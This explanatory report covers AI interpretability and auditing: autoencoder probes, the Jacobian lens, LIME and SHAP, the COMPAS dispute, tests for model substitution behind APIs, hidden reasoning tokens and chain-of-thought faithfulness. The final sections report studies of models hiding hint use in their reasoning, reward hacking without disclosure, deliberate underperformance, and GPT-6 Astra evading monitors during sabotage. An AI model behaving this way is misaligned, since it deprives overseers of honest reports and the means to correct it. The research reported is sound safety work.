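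The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, although the team thinks it could have found this another way.

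Other researchers had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) finds that adding sparse autoencoders to simple methods does not consistently improve probing, but allows that they may help with other tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes earlier studies for mostly judging autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error and rarely comparing them rigorously with standard alternatives.

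Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable features, a classifier restricted to a few of those features might not be better. He would also count the ordinary probe as a rival to interpretability, because its user gets a verdict without learning anything about the model. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. The team also changed its view because several other applications had failed.

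Marks is right that a detector can work well without explaining anything. Someone who uses a probe to flag harmful requests learns about as little about the reasons as a loan applicant learns from a lender's refusal. But his objection doesn't apply to all the results. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe, with no limit on the number of features, on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost important information, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete description of the model.

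By the end of the exchange, a member of the DeepMind team described sparse autoencoders as a way to group activations and suggest hypotheses, and no longer expected them to reveal the model's true concepts. Marks largely agreed, and accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive account should be disappointed. He had never expected one, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. The head of the DeepMind team explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of work it can check against practical goals.

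### Reading words the model has not written

A newer method doesn't require a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to produce. They calculate how a small change in the activations *h* at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Multiplying by *J*, and then by the model's own output weights *U*, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Apart from a rescaling step,

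scores = *U* · *J* · *h*

The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how it used the concept in that prompt.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. The lens's highest-scoring words at the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. On other prompts, the lens identified a bug in code and the function of a protein that the model had seen only as a sequence of letters.

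Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this activity to find out whether it matters. According to Anthropic, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could no longer do harder reasoning. The lens therefore seems to show something that the model uses. However, most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete. The lens is much easier to set up than a transcoder with millions of features, but its list of words doesn't show how the model combined them, so it can complement circuit tracing but not replace it.

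### Is the black box a myth?

In *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Salvaggio argues that AI companies exaggerate how mysterious their products are. In his view, people know how language models work: the models associate words in a mathematical space and continue a text in keeping with its prompt. He grants that nobody can say how a model derived particular associations from its training data, or edit those associations precisely. But he thinks companies use this gap in knowledge to make their products seem awe-inspiring and to draw attention away from things they could disclose, such as the training data, the hidden instructions they give a model and the rules for filtering its output.

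He is right about disclosure. None of those things is hard to read, and a company could publish its hidden instructions without any progress in interpretability. His article distinguishes what is secret from what is hard to read more clearly than most company statements do.

His account of what people already know is less convincing. He writes that "what appears most often in the dataset happens most often in the model's text". This may be true as a rough tendency, but it wouldn't have led anyone to predict that the model uses separate paths for the size and the last digit of a sum. Describing such computation as statistics is accurate but leaves out the mechanisms that researchers had to discover. Anthropic's own researchers didn't expect what they found in rhyming verse either. They set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, but found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit"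 and "habit", were already active before it began the second line of a couplet. When they inserted a chosen word at that point in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

The same experiments are also evidence against the companies' more dramatic descriptions of their models. Researchers identified an intermediate step, changed it and correctly predicted the new answer, which they couldn't have done if a model's computation were wholly unknowable. It would have been fairer to say in 2025 that most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation had not been decoded than to call the model a "black box".

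### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require a model's activations, and calculating those activations requires its weights. People outside large laboratories can now use the methods on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular open-weight models and a website run by Neuronpedia where people can explore the diagrams. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. A bank that ran its lending assistant on an open-weight model could hire someone to apply these methods to it.

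Customers of a closed model can't decode its computation because they never receive the activations. Someone who pays to use Claude can ask it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but she can't replace its internal representation of Texas with that of California and see whether the answer changes. Independent researchers can check that circuit tracing works on other models, but they depend on experiments by Anthropic, the company that sells Claude, for findings about Claude itself.

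## What can a user learn by querying a closed model?

Customers of a closed model can send it inputs and study the outputs. Researchers call this query access. Each query gives the user an input-output pair, and she wants to infer the function *f* that produced the outputs. Many other functions agree with *f* on every input she has tried but differ from it elsewhere, so how much she can conclude depends on what she already knows about *f*.

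### When three answers are enough

Suppose a user knows that a score has the linear form *pa* + *qb* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are two features. The model returns 5 at (0, 0), 7 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). These answers give *c* = 5, *p* = 2 and *q* = −3, in that order. The score is therefore 2*a* − 3*b* + 5, and she can predict every other answer without another query. The secret lending formula described earlier has the same form, so a clerk could recover it in three queries if the software displayed the score and not just "refuse".

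If she doesn't assume the score is linear, the same three answers also fit 2*a* − 3*b* + 5 + *kab* for any value of *k*, because *ab* was zero in all three queries. A fourth query at (1, 1) would reveal *k*, and if both features are yes-or-no, she would then have tried every possible input. But with 30 yes-or-no features, she would need 31 queries to recover a linear score and more than a billion to recover an arbitrary function.

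A user can't try every possible prompt on a language model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,256 tokens, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ prompts of only five tokens. The reply to each prompt is also usually random, so one query per prompt isn't enough. The model's answers to similar questions are some guide to what it will do next, since a trained network isn't an arbitrary function. But the user has no short formula to solve for, and she can't tell from the answers she has where the model will behave differently.

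### LIME and SHAP

Most people don't need to know the whole function a model computes. A rejected applicant, for example, wants to know what counted against her, and two popular methods are designed to find this out using queries alone. Both give post-hoc explanations, which are produced separately after the model has answered.

The first is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced as a way to explain any classifier. The software makes up inputs similar to the applicant's, queries the model on each, and fits a simple model *g* to the answers. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets it out, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

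Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* runs over the made-up inputs, π(*z*) is larger for inputs closer to the applicant's, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

Suppose a lender's closed model produces a risk score from two facts, whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether she has a new job, and the lender accepts anyone who scores below 25. An applicant for whom both are true scores 70.

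| Missed payment | New job | Risk score | Weight π |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 1 |

With these weights, the best-fitting linear *g* adds 40 points for the missed payment and 30 for the new job, and subtracts 3.3. She would learn from LIME that the missed payment mattered most.

The other method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. With *M* features, the share of feature *i* is

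φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. A feature's share is the average change it makes to the output across every order in which the features can be added. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30. If it comes after the new job, it raises the score from 20 to 70. Its share is the average of 20 and 50, which is 35. The same calculation gives 25 for the new job, and the two shares add up to the 60 points that separate this applicant from someone with neither problem.

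In this example, a feature counts as absent when it is set to the favourable answer. In practice, the software usually fills in values from other people's records, so the shares depend partly on whose records it uses.

LIME and SHAP agree about the order here but not about the amounts. If LIME gave all four rows equal weight, it would also produce 35 and 25, and if it ignored the first row, it would produce 50 and 40. All of these results are calculated correctly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the general-purpose version of SHAP as a combination of linear LIME and Shapley values. Because the methods are closely related, their agreement about a decision is weaker confirmation than it looks.

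Neither method shows the applicant what she most needs to know, that clearing the missed payment would lower her score from 70 to 20 and get her accepted. Someone who subtracted LIME's 40 or SHAP's 35 would expect a score of 30 or 35 and tell her not to bother reapplying. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), an applied paper that uses SHAP, warns against this reading because a Shapley value is an average over combinations of features, not the effect of removing one. Neither method shows that half of her 60 extra points come from having the two problems together, either. Submitting the changed application to the model would have given her new score directly.

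With more features, the methods need further assumptions. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that features are independent and the model is linear, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*. But real features are rarely independent. Software that combines them freely will query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the output may be a poor guide to how the model treats real people. A dishonest vendor could train a model to recognise such unrealistic inputs and treat them fairly, while discriminating against real applicants. *IDP-PGFE* notes that people can deliberately produce SHAP explanations that hide a model's biases.

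LIME's explanations can vary because it picks its made-up inputs at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty. A user can check for it by running LIME several times for the same prediction and comparing the explanations.

Some evidence suggests that LIME is useful despite this. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports experiments in which people without expertise used it to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and to improve an untrustworthy text classifier by changing its features. These tasks involve finding faults in a model as a whole, and an explanation that is good enough for that may still be wrong about a single output, such as the decision on one person's loan application.

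### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

To use LIME or SHAP, someone must be able to submit hundreds of invented cases to the model. Defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk program in the Loomis case, could not do this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on his form but could not show that it had affected the score. A single query with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had.

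Outsiders have had to work with the scores that officials had already given to real people. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Of the 7,214 people they could follow for two years, most were black or white:

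| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who stayed out of trouble, black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk rating.

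Northpointe, the vendor, replied with a 37-page critique. The company pointed to the last row, where the rating means roughly the same thing for both groups, and argued that the unequal errors were a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different score distributions.

A score could treat black and white defendants identically by Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and still produce most of the gap that ProPublica reported in how often people who don't reoffend are flagged. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score is applied to 1,000 people from each group. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who reoffend, and about 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then flags 510 black defendants, of whom 204 don't reoffend, which is 42% of the 490 black defendants who don't reoffend.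 It flags 390 white defendants, of whom 156 don't reoffend, which is 26% of the 610 white defendants who don't reoffend.

It would not produce the whole gap, because COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but ProPublica answered that counting only high scores widened the gap to three to one. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. This seems right, so part of the dispute was about which error rate matters, and seeing the secret formula would not have settled that.

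Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Critics could check ProPublica's work because it had published its data and code, whereas nobody outside Northpointe and its customers could check Northpointe's work in the same way.

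### Inferring the formula from the scores

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal records and later reoffending. The error rates describe what COMPAS did in Broward County, whatever formula produced the scores. The 45% figure, however, is easy to read as a finding that the formula itself penalises race or something closely tied to race.

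Rudin and colleagues disputed that reading by trying to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's guide presents the violence score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the result. The lowest possible score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. If the data include at least one such person at most ages, the lowest scores on a graph of score against age show the effect of age alone. Under the published formula, those scores should lie on a straight line.

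Rudin and colleagues estimate that the COMPAS violence score falls with age along a bent line. Each extra year lowers the score by about 0.205 until the age of 22, by 0.070 until nearly 35, by 0.040 until 48, and by 0.025 after that. Three more years therefore lower an 18-year-old's score by about 0.6, but a 50-year-old's by less than 0.1.

This matters for the 45% because black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones. If a statistical model handles age badly, it can attribute some of the effect of age to race. ProPublica's published table divides defendants into three age bands, rather than assuming that the effect of age is linear, as Rudin and colleagues say it did. But the bands still handle age badly, because the middle one treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as alike. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age effect from the scores, adding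 race barely improved their predictions of the remainder. In their best model of the violence score, it reduced the typical error only from 0.450 to 0.439. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That conclusion is less certain than the bend in the line. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and could not explain much of the remaining score with the criminal records they had. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

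Northpointe's response partly supported them. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) recounts that the company called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and said that discussing how it transforms the variables was beyond the guide's scope. So to recompute Loomis's score, his lawyer might have needed an unpublished transformation of age as well as the five missing weights.

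The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the effect of criminal history, which they had first described as weak, was somewhat clearer. The vendor could have corrected their definition in one sentence.

Even the number of inputs COMPAS uses is disputed. Researchers had often written that it used 137. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, the vendor, says that the risk assessment has only six, and that most of the rest concern a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues write that the violence score uses up to 26 of the 137 items. The vendor is probably counting combined scales, while the researchers are counting individual questions, but a user can't confirm this from the scores alone.

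### Checking which model an API serves

Customers of hosted language models can't even see which model is answering. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and a provider can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by running a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes accidental substitution in its definition of the problem.

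Gao and colleagues turned the question into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies from each. For any two replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which they match. She then calculates

distance = (average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the API's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two)

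Suppose the replies are single words. The trusted copy returns "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the API returns each half the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, two API replies match with probability 0.5, and one of each matches with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both returned "yes" at the same rate, the distance would differ from zero only by chance. To check whether chance explains the result, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random many times, and see how often the distance is at least as large as the original one.

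The test's power is the probability that it catches a real difference. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models whose text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical signature. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this in the paper and say the company did not see the research before its release.

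A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The cause could be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the provider's settings, and some of these would matter much more to a customer than others.

Researchers have since looked for ways to catch providers who try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a provider could recognise suspicious-looking queries and send only those to the real model, so its test uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one reply from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model for each prompt, then works out where the API's reply ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

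A dishonest provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles this case. The difficulty is that honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own settings for how random the replies are and add their own hidden instructions. These choices affect all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few that look out of place. The method scores each reply by how surprising its tokens are to a local copy of the advertised model:

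*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The test first adjusts the local copy's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the average *z* is about zero. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3. If there are more of these than honest settings would explain, the provider fails the test.

TokenRhythm's researchers adapted the two earlier tests to tolerate honest variation, then compared them with the new method using 200 requests, about 20 of which a substitute answered. In the main comparison, the earlier tests never detected the substitution. The new method detected it 33% to 100% of the time across the four main settings, and it wrongly flagged any of the 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But it never detected a 10% share of replies from one older version of the same model, served by the model's developer, when the replies were long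 and used the provider's default settings. A provider that substituted an older version might therefore escape detection. These are also a company's results for its own method, on only two advertised models.

Testers have begun to look at more than a model's text. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by which software tools they use in set situations, and reports that it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines three "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 to people who can't easily buy them directly. It found widespread differences from the official services, and some endpoints showed evidence consistent with false claims about the model being offered.

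All these methods need something trustworthy to compare against. Anyone with the hardware can run the published weights of Llama or Qwen for this purpose. A GPT-5 customer can compare a reseller's API with OpenAI's own, but has no independent copy of the model to check OpenAI's API against.

### Detecting changes over time

A user can compare the official API's current replies with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters are the same on both dates or that they have changed. The test by Gao and colleagues also works here, with last month's replies in place of the trusted copy's, but repeating it often across many models is expensive.

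Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect changes to a model. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over repeated requests for a single token and tests whether the average has moved. They report that this can detect a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It doesn't work if the vendor withholds the probabilities.

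A test that detects small shifts in a token's probability will also detect changes that no customer would notice. A customer can't tell from one such shift whether the vendor altered the weights or the hidden instructions, or whether the model has become worse at her task. But she does learn when to repeat her own tests, which is valuable because some vendors don't say how they number and retire versions.

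### How much a clean record proves

Suppose those tests go perfectly. A company sends a model 10,000 queries and finds no failures. If the model really fails on a fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

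If 10,000 queries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't rule out 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million queries without a failure.

This holds only if the test queries are a random sample of real use. If 1% of customers write in Welsh and the company tested the model only in English, the model could fail on every Welsh query, adding 10,000 failures per million uses, without changing the test record. The record is an even worse guide to how the model handles people who are trying to make it fail, since they look for the inputs that a random sample is least likely to contain. It also applies only to the version the company tested, and only if the vendor didn't treat the test queries differently.

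The company must also recognise failures. An impossible date is easy to spot, but a plausible and mistaken reason for refusing a loan is much harder. If reviewers miss half of the failures, finding none in 10,000 queries is compatible with about 600 failures in a million uses.

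## Does the reasoning text a model writes show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. Customers can't learn from test queries why a model gave a particular answer, and they might not learn it from the full reasoning text either, because the text may leave out what influenced the answer. The largest American providers also show customers only a summary of the text, or nothing at all.

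### Why providers hide the text

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid the full text. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please readers. The reasoning might then contain things the company didn't want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

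The monitoring argument has some merit. If customers could read the text, they would complain about the alarming parts, and a company that trained its model to stop writing them might only teach it to leave them out of the text. But a company can publish the text without training on the complaints. A simpler explanation is competitive advantage, the worry that rivals could train on the text. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted "competitive advantage" the same way and, as a developer, was unhappy with the decision.

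DeepSeek showed all of R1's reasoning text when it released the model in January 2025. According to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, users liked this so much that it put pressure on Western companies to do the same. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reports that OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning the next month, and that the model's earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text.

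AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Anthropic stopped showing the full reasoning text and switched to summaries with its next generation, the Claude 4 models. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues write in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all hide the text to protect their intellectual property and to limit leaks, since it can contain private data or harmful information that the visible answer leaves out. They also found that the hidden text could be recovered and was more detailed than the summaries.

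### What each provider shows

| Provider | Through the API | In the chat application |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (hosted models) | A count of the tokens; a summary on request | Summary |
| Anthropic | Nothing by default on newer models; a summary on request | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| xAI | Nothing | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Full text | Full text |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Full text | Full text |
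| Mistral (Magistral) | Full text | Full text |

The API entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on the companies' own documentation, most of it as of November 2026. The other entries come from a March 2026 survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) and may be out of date.

Chen and colleagues' survey lists Anthropic's API as returning the raw reasoning, which contradicts Panfilov and colleagues. The survey is mistaken, because Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. The survey counted a field called "thinking" as raw reasoning, probably because of its name, but the field holds a summary written by a separate model. If a customer instead asks one of the newer Claude models to include its internal reasoning in the answer, the model may refuse.

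Most providers that show the full reasoning text also release their models' weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model generates the reasoning text on their own hardware, so the developer cannot withhold it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide the full text, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but its hosted models do not.

### The developers' complaints

Developers building on these models had used the full text to find where a model went wrong. VentureBeat reported that when Google replaced it with a summary, users of Google's developer forum called the change a "massive regression", and one described having to guess why the model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the text in the Gemini app. He accepted that developers had good uses for the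 full text and said Google could explore bringing it back in its developer tool. The March 2026 survey still lists only summaries for Google.

"Cosmetic" is accurate about the model, whose answers stayed the same, but the developers were complaining about the loss of a diagnostic tool.

OpenAI's customers have had trouble getting even the summaries. In a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that o3 often returned no summary when they requested one. OpenAI replied that it knew of the problem and expected it under certain conditions, particularly when a request included tools for the model to use. It promised improvements and said that customers must verify their organisation before they can get summaries.

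The full text is also hard to read. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a sample of reasoning text that contained errors and asked them to find what caused them. Several said the text was too long, and four said they couldn't trace the conclusions back to their premises. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. A good summary would help most readers, but they would need the full text to check it.

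### Paying for hidden tokens

Customers pay for the reasoning text even when they can't see it. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens at the same rate as answer tokens, and Anthropic charges for the full text, not the shorter summary customers see. The provider reports how many tokens the model used, and the customer can't check the count.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the company's flagship model in November 2026 at $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer receives a 300-token answer and the API reports 6,000 reasoning tokens. She pays about 25 cents, including 24 cents for text she never sees. If the model had used only 5,000 reasoning tokens, she would have overpaid by 4 cents, and nothing in the response would show it. Over a million such requests, she would overpay by $40,000.

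Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, don't claim to have caught any provider inflating its counts. They point out that providers have a financial incentive to do so, and they built a tool that might detect it. The tool is a small language model that estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the answer alone. They trained it on questions that DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller model derived from it had answered, because the reasoning text for these was available and they could count its tokens. Part of the training rewarded each estimate according to

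reward = max(0, 1 − |estimate − true count| / true count)

If the true count is 4,000, an estimate of 3,000 scores 0.75, and an estimate of 8,000 or more scores 0. A classifier first sorts each question by subject, then a version of the tool trained on that subject makes the estimate.

The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the tool with a much cruder method that uses only the lengths of the question and the answer. Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true number.

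| Subject | Correct estimates, tool | Correct estimates, lengths only | Error in the total, tool | Error in the total, lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 68% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 27% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Coding | 58% | 45% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 60% | 45% | 16.7% | 1.4% |

A customer couldn't use the tool to dispute the charge for a single request, because about four in ten of its estimates for coding questions are off by a third or more. The errors partly cancel over many requests, so a customer could probably use it to detect a provider that inflated every count by 30%, but not one that inflated them by 5%.

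Surprisingly, the crude method comes closer on the totals. Wang and colleagues say this is because it memorised the dataset's overall pattern. If so, it would do worse for a customer whose questions were unlike those it was trained on.

The larger obstacle is that the tool must be trained on examples of the provider's own reasoning text. A company that hides the text would have to release some of it, and the auditor would have to confirm that it was genuine. Wang and colleagues tested the tool on text from DeepSeek's models, where anyone can count the tokens, but not on bills from a provider that hides the text.

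### Text that leaves out the cause

Suppose a provider did show everything. The earlier formula for a model's output was *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input and *w* the weights. A reasoning model uses *x* to write some reasoning text *r*, and then produces

answer = *f*(*x*, *r*; *w*)

The reasoning text affects the answer because the model takes it as input. But the model also takes the question as input, so something in the question can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning text. A faithful text would report what produced the answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was not faithful, because it described carrying the 1, which is not how Claude got the sum.

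In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers measured how often models leave out such an influence. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including one saying that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and one presenting the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

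Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models' reasoning text mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers then trained a model in six settings where the hints pointed to wrong answers and the training rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it wrote a long justification of the wrong answer instead.

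These results mean that when the reasoning text doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no effect. Suppose an applicant's postcode sways half of a lender's automated decisions, and the reasoning text mentions the postcode in 25% of those cases and in no others. Out of 1,000 decisions, the postcode sways 500, and the text mentions it in 125. Of the other 875 decisions, the postcode swayed 375, or 43%. So if a text doesn't mention the postcode, the chance that it swayed the decision falls only from 50% to 43%. In this example, a text that does mention the postcode shows that it swayed the decision.

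The 25% figure can't be assumed to apply to lending, because the hints were artificial and both models are now old. The study also measured what the models left out of their reasoning, which doesn't show that the steps they did write down had no effect on their answers.

Kambhampati doubts even that the steps mean what they appear to mean. He and his co-authors cite experiments in which models trained on false reasoning text with correct final answers learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully prepared text. They add that the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models checks only the final result. A model could therefore learn to write any text that leads to correct answers, even if the steps would make no sense as an argument. This is a good reason not to treat the text as a proof, but it may still contain useful evidence about how the model reached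 its answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

A monitor can detect a particular kind of misbehaviour from reasoning text that isn't a faithful account, as long as the text contains enough to reveal it. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance about monitorability, because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning text will have trouble keeping signs of misbehaviour out of it.

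The reassurance lasted about six months. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. The company had tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

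| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Just telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage from the card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

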